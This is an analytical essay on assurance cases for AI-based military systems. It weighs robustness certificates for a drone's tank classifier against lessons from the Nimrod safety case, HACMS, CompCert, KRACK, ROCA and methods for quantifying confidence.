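An assurance document misled the people responsible for the Nimrod, a large British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the government and concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that leaking fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

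The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case for safety. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. But the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

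BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished its part, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The project team, which did the job of a program office, did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. Each organisation could take some comfort from the involvement of the other two.

The comparison with robustness certificates is limited because the Nimrod safety case contained serious errors, whereas a certificate can be valid, and a certifier's result doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks the model should pass. But Haddon-Cave's findings concern how people used the document, and a program office that already believes its model is robust could use a certificate in the same way, as a reason to stop looking for problems. It would then file the drone's 61% without asking whether an enemy's attack is likely to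 stay within a radius of 0.5.

### Fewer outside testers

A reviewer who does not answer to the program office can help protect against this. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half the previous number, and ended the office's contractor support.

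Despite the cuts, the law still requires operational tests in realistic conditions before a major weapon goes into full-rate production, and the armed services' own test organisations still carry them out. But the central office now has fewer specialists to provide outside scrutiny of each plan, so a plan that tests only small pixel changes is more likely to go unnoticed. A program office with little expert help may also find a ready-made percentage labelled "certified" more appealing.

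That is a reason for concern, but it is not evidence of harm. There appears to be no public case, before or since the cuts, of a program office using a robustness certificate to avoid a test.

Two months before Hegseth's order, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of how the Pentagon tests AI. It cautions that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. It advises program offices to start talking to testers and operators early, and to keep revising their measures together as plans for using the system change. For the drone, those conversations would show whether certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 has anything to do with the attacks operators expect.

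## What happened when other systems relied on narrow proofs and certificates?

Robustness certificates have almost no record in fielded systems, but engineers in older fields have long relied on proofs and certificates. In the cases below, nobody found a proved property that failed while the proof's assumptions held. Testers and attackers did find many faults in what the proofs left out, and the people relying on the proofs often didn't know where the limits were.

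### An unmanned helicopter under attack

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, usually with software that checks each step. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used it to protect vehicles from hackers. The aircraft it used were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

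Under the programme's threat model, attackers had the source code and knew everything about the design, but had no physical access to the vehicle (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017). The researchers also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) adds two more limits. An attacker who steals an authorised user's identity can give the aircraft any order, including one to crash, and nobody can prevent an attacker from jamming the radio link.

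A red team first attacked the original aircraft. It took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter's software within an hour. The researchers then rewrote much of the software and proved several properties of the new version, including that the quadcopter drops every malformed or unauthenticated message and that its software is memory safe. Memory safety rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. The red team spent six weeks attacking the new version and could not break in.

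In the next phase, both aircraft used seL4, a small operating system core with a proof that it can keep programs in separate compartments from interfering with each other. The researchers gave the red team full control of one compartment, which on the quadcopter held the camera software. The team destroyed that software in flight but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. In later tests, which went beyond remote attacks, the helicopter withstood an infected device plugged into its USB socket and malicious code hidden in its camera software. By the end of the programme, according to DARPA, the red team was attacking the helicopter while it flew with two test pilots on board.

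In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". The team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the last phase.

This is strong evidence that the proofs held, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them. The original quadcopter received its commands unencrypted, so ordinary encryption would have stopped some of the first attacks. The researchers also reorganised the software, which might have helped even without proofs. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had verified. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer, which ran seL4, shielded the flight computer from outside contact. Separating these effects would require a second team to rebuild the same aircraft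 just as carefully without proofs.

### Faults at the edges of verified software

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. The CompCert compiler has a proof that the translated program does the same thing as the original. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers by generating random programs, translating each one with several compilers and comparing the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they reported about 325 bugs.

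The most dangerous kind of compiler bug is a wrong-code error, in which the compiler produces a program that gives wrong answers. Yang and colleagues found six in CompCert that gave no warning, including one that treated −1 as larger than 1. All six were in the front end, an early stage of translation, in code that the proof did not cover.

Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert put the number −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which cannot hold anything below −32,768. The description left out this limit because CompCert's developers correctly assumed the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers.

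Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where the proof applied, although they had found some in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, tests using about six years of processor time had found no wrong-code errors in the development version.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The developers had proofs that their programs carried out these protocols correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 bugs.

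| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its users | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that stops it from carrying out a repeated request twice |
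| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked a crash in the proving software and reported that incorrect programs had passed |

One of the 11 was in code that a tool generated from Verdi's verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed because it ran out of a type of working memory while listing the missed requests. The proof established that the list would be correct, but the developers had not asked how much memory it would need.

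IronFleet's developers did not consider the repeated requests a bug. They knew their specification gave no guarantee about them, and thought the application using IronFleet could handle repeats. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most people building such applications would expect such a guarantee. Even specialists can therefore disagree about what a proof should cover.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular, but none of the 16 bugs they found was in a protocol. When they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, they found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report problems.

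### Wi-Fi's two proofs

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This "four-way handshake" confirms that both sides know the password and gives them a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. Vanhoef (2017) told the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade body that certifies Wi-Fi products, that a 2005 proof had shown the key stays secret. According to his conference slides, researchers had also proved the encryption protocol secure. For over a decade, the only known attack on the handshake was guessing the password.

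In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens then described KRACK, an attack that breaks the combination. The attacker blocks the phone's final message, so the access point resends its previous one. The phone then reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter that should make the encryption of every packet different. As a result, the phone reuses counter values with the same key, and an attacker who can guess the contents of an earlier packet can work out what is in a later one.

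The attacker never learns the agreed key, so the handshake's proof still holds. The encryption protocol's proof assumes that no counter value is used twice with the same key, but the handshake allowed such repeats. Neither proof covered when or how often a device should install the key. Someone who knew that both parts had proofs could easily have concluded that the whole connection was secure.

Later formal models allowed for repeated counter values, and researchers used them to reproduce the attack and prove that certain countermeasures protect the keys. So formal methods could have covered this danger from the start if the earlier models had included repeated values.

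A military system could have a similar gap. Suppose the drone's classifier has robustness certificates, and a second supplier has proved that the tracking software never loses a tank once the tank is correctly labelled. This proof assumes that the label is correct, but the certificates show only that it is stable. If the program office just notes that both components have proofs, it may not realise that neither supplier has shown the labels to be right.

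### Windows 2000 and a certified chip

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. An official certificate under this standard rests largely on evaluators' work, so it is closer to a certificate of airworthiness than to a mathematical proof. Its meaning depends on the protection profile, which sets out the security functions the product needs and the conditions it is meant for, and on the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which indicates how rigorously the developers and evaluators worked.

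In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4). Microsoft "heavily touted" the certificate, according to RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). In its *Overview* of the certificate, Microsoft explained that a higher level means more confidence that a product's security functions work correctly and effectively.

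The profile was much less demanding than this might suggest. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* quotes the profile's assumption of a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection only against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. Windows 2000 could meet every requirement in the profile and still be easy for a determined attacker to compromise. The evaluators need not have made any mistake, since their certificate did not cover such attackers.

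Reading the profile did not necessarily clear this up, because it described the risk in its intended environment as "moderate". The operating-system developer Jonathan Shapiro (2002) called that word very unfortunate in *Windows 2000 declared secure*. He thought that the Common Criteria community tended towards "grade inflation", slightly exaggerating what each level achieved because it was afraid of making assurance look impossibly difficult.

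The failure of a certified security chip is harder to excuse. The German manufacturer Infineon supplied chips for security tokens and for checking that a computer starts up with the right software. Many of them generated keys for RSA, an encryption method that is secure only if nobody can work out two secret prime numbers from their public product. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed that the chips' software chose primes with a regular structure. This flaw, known as ROCA, left far fewer possible primes than the key length suggested.

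An attacker needed only the public key and enough computing time. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimated that breaking a common type of key, 2,048 bits long, would take at most 17 days and $40,300 with 1,000 rented machines. A 1,024-bit key would take at most 45 minutes and $76. Nemec and his co-authors (2017) estimated that tens of millions of devices or more were affected.

CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, notes that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+, a higher level than Windows 2000 received. Buyers of a certified security chip would expect it to generate strong keys. Either the evaluators missed the flaw or their task did not include closely examining the mathematics of key generation. The security company RSA, in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), described the flaw as subtle and not typical of amateur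 cryptography.

The certificates in the ROCA case were based on an evaluation rather than a mathematical proof, so the case doesn't count against proofs. It is more relevant to the authority that decides whether forces may use an AI system. If that authority accepts the supplier's certified accuracy without asking anyone to check the certifying software, its approval could hide a flaw for years, as the certificates did with ROCA.

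### How readers noticed or missed the limits

Six well-known cases cannot show how often proofs fail in practice. The proved properties held, which is unsurprising because a correct proof guarantees them whenever its assumptions are true. The more useful finding is that the proofs seem to have been correct and to have applied to software that people ran. The faults in IronFleet's tools show that this cannot be taken for granted.

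The attackers also had different amounts of freedom. In the first phase of HACMS, the red team had orders to attack only by radio and leave the hardware alone. Vanhoef and Piessens could look for weaknesses anywhere in the Wi-Fi connection, and found one that the proofs did not cover. An enemy trying to deceive a drone is also free to look for weaknesses outside what has been proved.

Readers' chances of noticing a known limit depended on where the writer put it. Fisher and colleagues, like Cofer and colleagues, describe the attacker before giving the results. Fisher's one-page summary for a formal methods meeting, *DARPA's HACMS Program*, does not mention physical access, jamming or stolen identities. She writes that the red team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles, and refers readers to the longer paper.

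The longer paper also omits a qualification. Yang and colleagues wrote that they could find no wrong-code errors in the "under-development version" of CompCert. Fisher and colleagues quote the sentence without those words, so it seems to apply to CompCert in general. They mention the earlier bugs just before the quotation, but anyone who copied only the quotation would leave that out.

Quoting only part of a study can also make a proof look worse than it is. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) warned that a partial quotation of Fonseca and colleagues' paper on a system safety mailing list might mislead, and added the finding that none of the bugs was in the protocols. Jones (2017) replied that the real question was which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4's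 10,000 lines of code took about two person-years to design and write, and another 11 to prove correct. Jones's challenge is fair, because a team could do a great deal of ordinary testing in 11 person-years.

The limit on the Windows 2000 result was in a separate document from the headline. METU OpenCourseWare recommends writing the result as "CAPP/EAL4", where CAPP is the profile's name, so that readers at least know there is a profile to look up. The same approach would not have helped with Wi-Fi, because nobody had written down the missing condition about installing keys, and careful readers could have studied both proofs without finding it.

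Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend testing the assumptions directly. They built tools that, for example, duplicate network messages and interrupt disk writes to check whether the software around the verified program still works. Together with their other tests, these can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They also test the verifier by giving it incorrect programs, which it should reject. The drone's evaluators could similarly test the certifier on pictures for which they already have a successful attack inside the radius. If it certifies any of them, it is faulty.

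### Why a robustness certificate proves less than a software proof

One security requirement for the HACMS aircraft was that they execute only well-formed commands from the ground station. An army would want this behaviour, and a proof of it covers every message that could arrive, including those no tester thought of. A robustness certificate shows only that a model's label for one picture stays the same under small changes to that picture. Developers cannot prove that a model recognises tanks the way they can prove that a program rejects forged commands, because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show a tank.

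Suppose the aircraft's message filter had come with the equivalent of a robustness certificate, a supplier's proof that changing up to two characters in any of 610 test commands never alters the filter's decision to accept or reject it. A filter that accepts everything would pass on all 610, while a correct filter would fail on every genuine command, because it should reject a command if an attacker has changed even one character. Stability is a much more sensible requirement for image models, but a useless model can meet it just as easily.

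A software proof also provides a second check on the developers' work. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate a proved property only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it. With a robustness certificate, however, a single model error can be enough to produce a certified wrong label.

Certified accuracy reduces the difference for test pictures, where people have supplied the correct labels, but not for the new pictures the drone will see in use. Software specifications can also be wrong or incomplete, as IronFleet's critics would argue, but developers can correct them and repeat the proof, which they can't do for a tank because they have no complete specification of one.

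The two kinds of proof also affect users differently. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling when the aircraft ran the verified software, and Fisher and colleagues report that programs translated by CompCert run about 7% to 12% slower than those from a popular compiler at its usual settings. Most of the burden falls on the developers who write the proofs. With certified training, much of the burden falls on the operator, because the model mislabels more ordinary pictures.

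HACMS included computer vision in the quadcopter's camera software, which drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour. The researchers did not try to verify this software, but used it as an example of an untrusted component whose failure the rest of the aircraft should be able to survive. When the red team destroyed it, the quadcopter kept flying because nothing essential to flight depended on it. A reconnaissance drone that lost its vision software would also stay in the air, but it could no longer provide the labels it was sent to produce.

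Software proofs could still help protect those labels. Developers might prove that only authenticated pictures reach the model, or that no other program on the drone can alter the model's internal values, but neither proof would show that the model can recognise a tank under a camouflage net.

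## How much weight should a certificate carry in an assurance case?

An assessor who knows what the drone's certificates cover still has to decide how much a certified accuracy of 61% should raise confidence that the model will label vehicles correctly when an enemy interferes. Researchers have proposed several ways to weigh such evidence, but in each the answer depends on how likely the enemy is to attack within the certified radius, and a certificate does not provide that probability.

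### The doubt that a certificate removes

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein observe in *Eliminative Induction* that there is no agreed way to explain how much confidence an assurance case justifies. They had already addressed the problem in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), which the US Defense Department funded. They propose eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false, then try to rule out each one. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), Goodenough defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so it grows as engineers remove doubts.

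These doubts, or defeaters, come in three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim is false, such as a hazard in a system that is supposed to be safe. An undermining defeater is a reason the evidence is wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even if the evidence is right. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same approach to mathematical proofs, which also leave doubts for engineers to remove.

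For the drone, the relevant claim is that deliberate interference rarely changes a label. An assessor might list these doubts.

| Reason for doubt | Kind | Effect of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy changes the image feed by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm | Rebutting | Removes the doubt for 610 of 1,000 test pictures |
| An enemy changes the feed by more than that | Rebutting | None |
| An enemy paints, covers or imitates vehicles | Rebutting | None |
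| An enemy plants a large visual trigger through the training data | Rebutting | None |
| The certifying software has a fault | Undermining | Introduces this doubt |
| The drone carries a different model from the one the evaluator examined | Undermining | Introduces this doubt |
| Attacks in war differ from those the proof covers | Undercutting | Introduces this doubt |

The certificate deals with one doubt, and only for some of the images. Engineers can remove the two undermining doubts with fairly little effort by testing the certifier and comparing files. The last doubt is much harder to remove because it concerns the enemy's behaviour.

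Counting the doubts a certificate answers in such a table can mislead. This certificate answers one of the four rebutting doubts, but if only one attack in twenty uses small changes to the feed, it deals with at most 5% of the attacks. The count also depends on how someone writes the list. A supplier could split the first row into changes made at the relay, at the receiver and in storage, and the certificate would then answer three doubts out of six without any new evidence.

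### Weighing doubts of different importance

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) offers a way to give doubts different weights. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging assurance cases, and DARPA supported this part of the work. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters. They calculate confidence only after resolving every defeater or showing that its remaining risk is negligible.

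This order matters for the drone because, if nobody has tested the model against camouflage, the claim that interference rarely changes a label lacks support. The assessment then stops, however high the certified accuracy. Assurance 2.0 does allow some doubts to remain, but Bloomfield and Rushby require assessors to consider how likely they are to be wrong about each one and how bad the result could be. Assessors also consider the doubts together, because ten minor warnings from a software checker might be acceptable when a hundred are not. The doubt about camouflage could hardly count as negligible, since an enemy can cover a tank with a net.

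When the argument passes these checks, confidence in a claim is the assessor's own estimate of the probability that it is true. If the supporting claims deal with separate risks, Bloomfield and Rushby weight each one by its share of the total:

confidence in the main claim = Σ (confidence in supporting claim i × weight i).

In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, a second alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system handles them. Weighting these figures by share of risk gives 90.5%. The argument also needs a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the reasoning works. Here, the sideclaim is that the three categories don't overlap and together cover all the risk. With 99% confidence in the sideclaim, overall confidence is 0.905 × 0.99, or 89.6%.

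Suppose, with invented numbers, that small changes to the feed account for 5% of the drone's risk from interference, and that a certificate raises confidence that the drone can resist them from 40% to 90%. Confidence that it can resist all other interference stays at 50%. Weighted by share of risk, overall confidence rises from 49.5% to 52%. A plain average of 90% and 50% would give 70%, which greatly overstates the certificate's effect.

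When two pieces of evidence address the same risk independently, Bloomfield and Rushby use a different rule and multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and automated analysis gives 90%, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%. This rule would be wrong for a certificate and a red team that tried only small changes, because neither covers camouflage. On the pictures where the proof succeeded, the red team's attacks only check the certifier.

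A certificate also depends on the certifier working, the right model being on the drone and a proof existing for the picture. Confidence falls quickly when several conditions must all hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. In the example that Bloomfield and Rushby rework, a developer has to detect a new kind of attack, update the safety case and take the system offline, all within a week. Confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, so confidence in all three together was about 22%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* concludes that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for the individual claims at the bottom of such an argument.

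Assessors can also calculate what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R₁ the risk if it is and R₂ the risk without it. The drone's certificate implies that an attack inside the radius causes a wrong label on at most 39% of pictures like those in the test. If the program office is 60% sure that the enemy will stay inside the radius, and assumes that 95% of larger attacks would succeed, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.39 + 0.4 × 0.95, or about 61%. The last two inputs are guesses, but they affect the result more than the certificate does.

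### The case against numerical confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve such methods and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. They pointed out that proponents usually present one example with a plausible answer, when a controlled experiment or a study of past projects would be a much better test.

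They also changed the proponents' examples and obtained absurd results, several of which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. In one, overall confidence stays high because nineteen supporting claims are strong, even though the twentieth is very weak. In another, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. In a third, when confidence that a list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from about 90.0% to 86.4%.

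Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject the first and third arguments before any calculation, because nobody could accept the weak claims as true. They call the second example contrived, since the parts of a real argument are rarely arbitrary. This objection is less convincing for attacks on a drone, where engineers could divide the possibilities in many ways. Explicit weights solve the arithmetic problem. If the first claim has half the weight, its ten parts share that half and the answer stays at 72.5%. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and there is no sound basis for choosing them to the nearest 5% when they depend on which attack an enemy will choose.

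Describing confidence in words has problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also note that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, despite their engineers' serious concerns. For a certificate, the safest way to use these formulas is to try a range of weights and see whether the decision changes. If the drone is acceptable only when small changes make up at least half of all attacks, the program office needs to find out whether they do.

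The weights can also change after the drone enters service. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose marking a claim as reopened when monitoring shows that one of its assumptions has failed. They illustrate the wider approach with a robot that inspects nuclear stores. If an intruder were found in the drone's data link, small changes to the feed would become more likely. A captured stock of decoys would make such changes less important.

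### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

A British military software standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate arguments, one based on a proof and the other on statistical testing. Such "multi-legged" arguments seem attractive because one leg might hold if the other fails. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies how much the second leg adds.

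Two legs, testing and proof, support the claim that a safety system fails fewer than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. For the testing leg, engineers run the system many times and use an "oracle", a procedure that judges whether each response was right. For the proof leg, they show that the program matches its specification. The oracle or the specification could be wrong, and the two errors are likely to occur together, because anyone who doubts the specification also has reason to doubt the oracle.

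Littlewood and Wright represented these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with tables that give each fact's probability depending on the others. They examined the case where the proof succeeds and the tests find no failures. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt by two-thirds, for instance from 9% to 3%. They warn against multiplying the two legs' doubts together. That would give 99% confidence from two legs at 90% each, but it assumes the legs are independent, which is unlikely because they share a specification.

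They also found that an entirely favourable second leg can sometimes reduce confidence. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

- An expert is 90% sure that the specification is right. The proof succeeds, so the expert is 90% confident in the system.
- If the specification is right, so is the oracle. The system meets its target but may still fail occasionally for reasons outside the proof, so a very long test has a 60% chance of finding no failures.
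- If the specification is wrong, the system misses its target. The oracle has the same mistake and accepts the wrong responses, so the test has a 95% chance of finding no failures.

The test then finds no failures. The expert's confidence should now be

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.54/0.635,

or about 85%. It has fallen by five points because a perfect result was more likely from a faulty oracle than from a good system. If the chance of a clean test with a correct specification had been 99%, confidence would have risen, though only to 90.4%.

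Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. But a drone programme could easily create the necessary link between its two legs. If the supplier's reference labels wrongly list one type of truck as a tank, the model may learn the same mistake. The mistake would raise the model's certified accuracy, and also its score in trials that use the same labels. An independently labelled set of pictures would help to break the link.

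The same reasoning gives a test for any piece of evidence. It supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring the difference with the logarithm of

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Suppose an assessor gives the drone's model a 50% chance of resisting the attacks an enemy will use. If a resistant model has a 50% chance of reaching a certified accuracy of 61% and a vulnerable one has a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and the certificate raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to about 56%. If a resistant model has an 80% chance of passing a demanding trial with real camouflage and a vulnerable one has a 10% chance, the ratio is 8, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to about 89%. These probabilities are also invented, but robustness to small changes has been a poor guide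 to robustness against fog and patches, which suggests that the certificate's ratio should be close to 1.

### Reliability from robustness and operational profile

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), from several British universities and Dstl, present a way to turn evidence about individual inputs into a claim about a model. They hold that proofs of local robustness cannot justify a claim about system safety by themselves. They use such proofs to support some initial confidence in the model, then add results from operation. The proofs support only a partial belief about the failure rate, so the calculation uses whichever complete belief consistent with it gives the worst prediction. Commanders could restrict the system's use at first and relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

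*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines robustness with the operational profile in a five-step method.

1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells. Each cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between examples with different correct labels, so that one correct label applies throughout the cell.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input in real use will fall in cell i. The evaluators do this by fitting a smooth curve to collected data, which does not need labels.
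3. Find the correct label for each cell from the labelled examples in it. If there are none, use the label that the model itself gives most often. If examples in the same cell have different labels, count every answer there as wrong.
4. Feed the model random inputs from each cell and estimate the share λᵢ that it labels wrongly.
5. Multiply each error rate by the probability of its cell and add the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

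The result λ is the probability that the model mislabels the next input. Because λᵢ measures how often the label is wrong, a classifier that always gives the same answer does not score better for being stable.

A drone example with invented figures has three groups of cells. Desert pictures make up 60% of use and have an error rate of 2%, woodland pictures make up 30% with a rate of 10%, and snow pictures make up 10% with a rate of 30%. The error rate weighted by use is 0.012 + 0.03 + 0.03, or 7.2%, while the unweighted average is 14%.

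Zhao and colleagues tried the method on points scattered over a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells, and on two standard image sets.

| Data | Error on ordinary test set | Average error across cells | Error weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting increases the error on the square because many inputs fall near the boundary between the two labels, where the model makes most of its mistakes. It reduces the error on MNIST, so the model must do better there in the cells that inputs are more likely to reach. In both image sets, the weighted error is well above the ordinary test error, which shows how much testing only one point in each neighbourhood can miss.

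The image results are rougher than the others. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, so testing every cell for an image is infeasible. Zhao and colleagues compressed each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16, divided this smaller space into cells, and tested only the most likely ones. At the speeds they report, testing the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells one at a time would take about 43 hours. They also left out the uncertainty of the image estimates, so these figures have no confidence limits.

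An assurance case would also need to support other assumptions. The collected data must represent real use, but developers often deliberately balance their training data across categories. The estimates for different cells must be independent, which Zhao and colleagues accept is hard to justify. The model's own answers must be good enough to label the empty cells. The paper also carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the views or policy of the Ministry of Defence.

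The evaluator can use a proof at step 4 of this calculation. If the proof covers only part of a cell, the evaluator can assume the classifier is wrong in the rest. But in a picture with thousands of values, a proof that stops slightly short of the cell's edge covers almost none of its volume. Suppose a cell for a CIFAR-10 picture allows each of the 3,072 values to vary within some range, and the proof covers 90% of each range. It then covers 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cell, which is less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰, so the cautious estimate of the error rate is still practically 100%. Random testing gives a far more useful estimate of reliability here, even though the proof is more informative about a deliberate attack.

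Dong, Huang and colleagues place the method inside a full assurance case in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They break a safety target for the whole vehicle into targets for its parts and provide argument templates for the classifier. Their case studies include simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They agree with earlier work that asking whether any adversarial example exists is usually too strict, because every application tolerates some risk and engineers want to know how common such examples are.

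That is reasonable for accidents, but an enemy can choose inputs that are rare in the operational profile. In the three-terrain example, an enemy who can wait for snow faces a model with an error rate of 30%, however rarely the drone flies over snow in ordinary use. An enemy who controls the image feed can also choose a point inside a cell. The method assumes that inputs within a cell are spread evenly, so if one in 10,000 causes an error, the cell's error rate is 0.01%, but an attacker who can find and submit such an input succeeds every time.

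A robustness certificate covers the worst input, but only within its radius. An assurance case could use the weighted error rate to support a claim about ordinary reliability and the certificate to support one about small, deliberate changes to the input. Neither measures how the drone will perform when an enemy chooses the scene.

### When a certificate does more harm than good

A certificate can also do net harm if people cancel other tests because of it. In the example of 100 attempts to hide a tank, the certificate did net harm when the chance of cancellation was above about 31%, but that threshold depends heavily on how often the enemy uses small changes.

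In another invented example, small changes to the image feed make up 5% of an enemy's attacks, and certified training cuts their success rate from 0.8 to 0.3. This lowers the success rate across all attacks by 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. The program office also plans camouflage trials and other tests, which would let engineers cut the success rate of the other 95% by 0.1. If the office cancels these tests because the model is "certified", it loses an overall reduction of 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095.

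Let p be the probability that the certificate leads to cancellation. On average the certificate does more harm than good if 0.095p is greater than 0.025, which happens when p is above about 26%. In general, if w is the certified route's share of attacks, g the fall in success on that route and t the fall that the cancelled tests would have brought elsewhere, the threshold is

p = wg / ((1 − w)t).

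The table keeps g at 0.5 and shows how the threshold changes.

| Certified route's share of attacks | Threshold if the tests would cut other attacks by 0.1 | Threshold if they would cut them by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 26% | 13% |
| 10% | 56% | 28% |
| 20% | Never reached | 63% |

The certificate is worth having when small changes make up 20% of attacks, even if it always displaces the weaker set of tests. But when they make up only 1%, even a slight risk that it will displace those tests is enough to make it harmful.

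The calculation also leaves out that certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose an enemy interferes with 100 of every 1,000 pictures and every wrong label does the same harm. Reducing the attack success rate by 0.025 prevents 2.5 wrong labels, but raising the error rate on the other 900 pictures by only 0.28 percentage points would cancel this benefit. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, certified training at the smaller CIFAR-10 limit raised the error rate on ordinary pictures by 12.5 points, which would mean about 112 extra wrong labels. A certificate can therefore do net harm even if it replaces no tests, unless attacks are common or far more damaging than ordinary mistakes.

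### If the enemy chooses the best route

The fixed share of 5% assumes that the enemy keeps using small changes after the certificate has made them less effective. A capable enemy would switch. If it always picks the attack with the highest chance of success, the value of a certificate is the fall in that highest chance:

gain = max(a, b) − max(a′, b),

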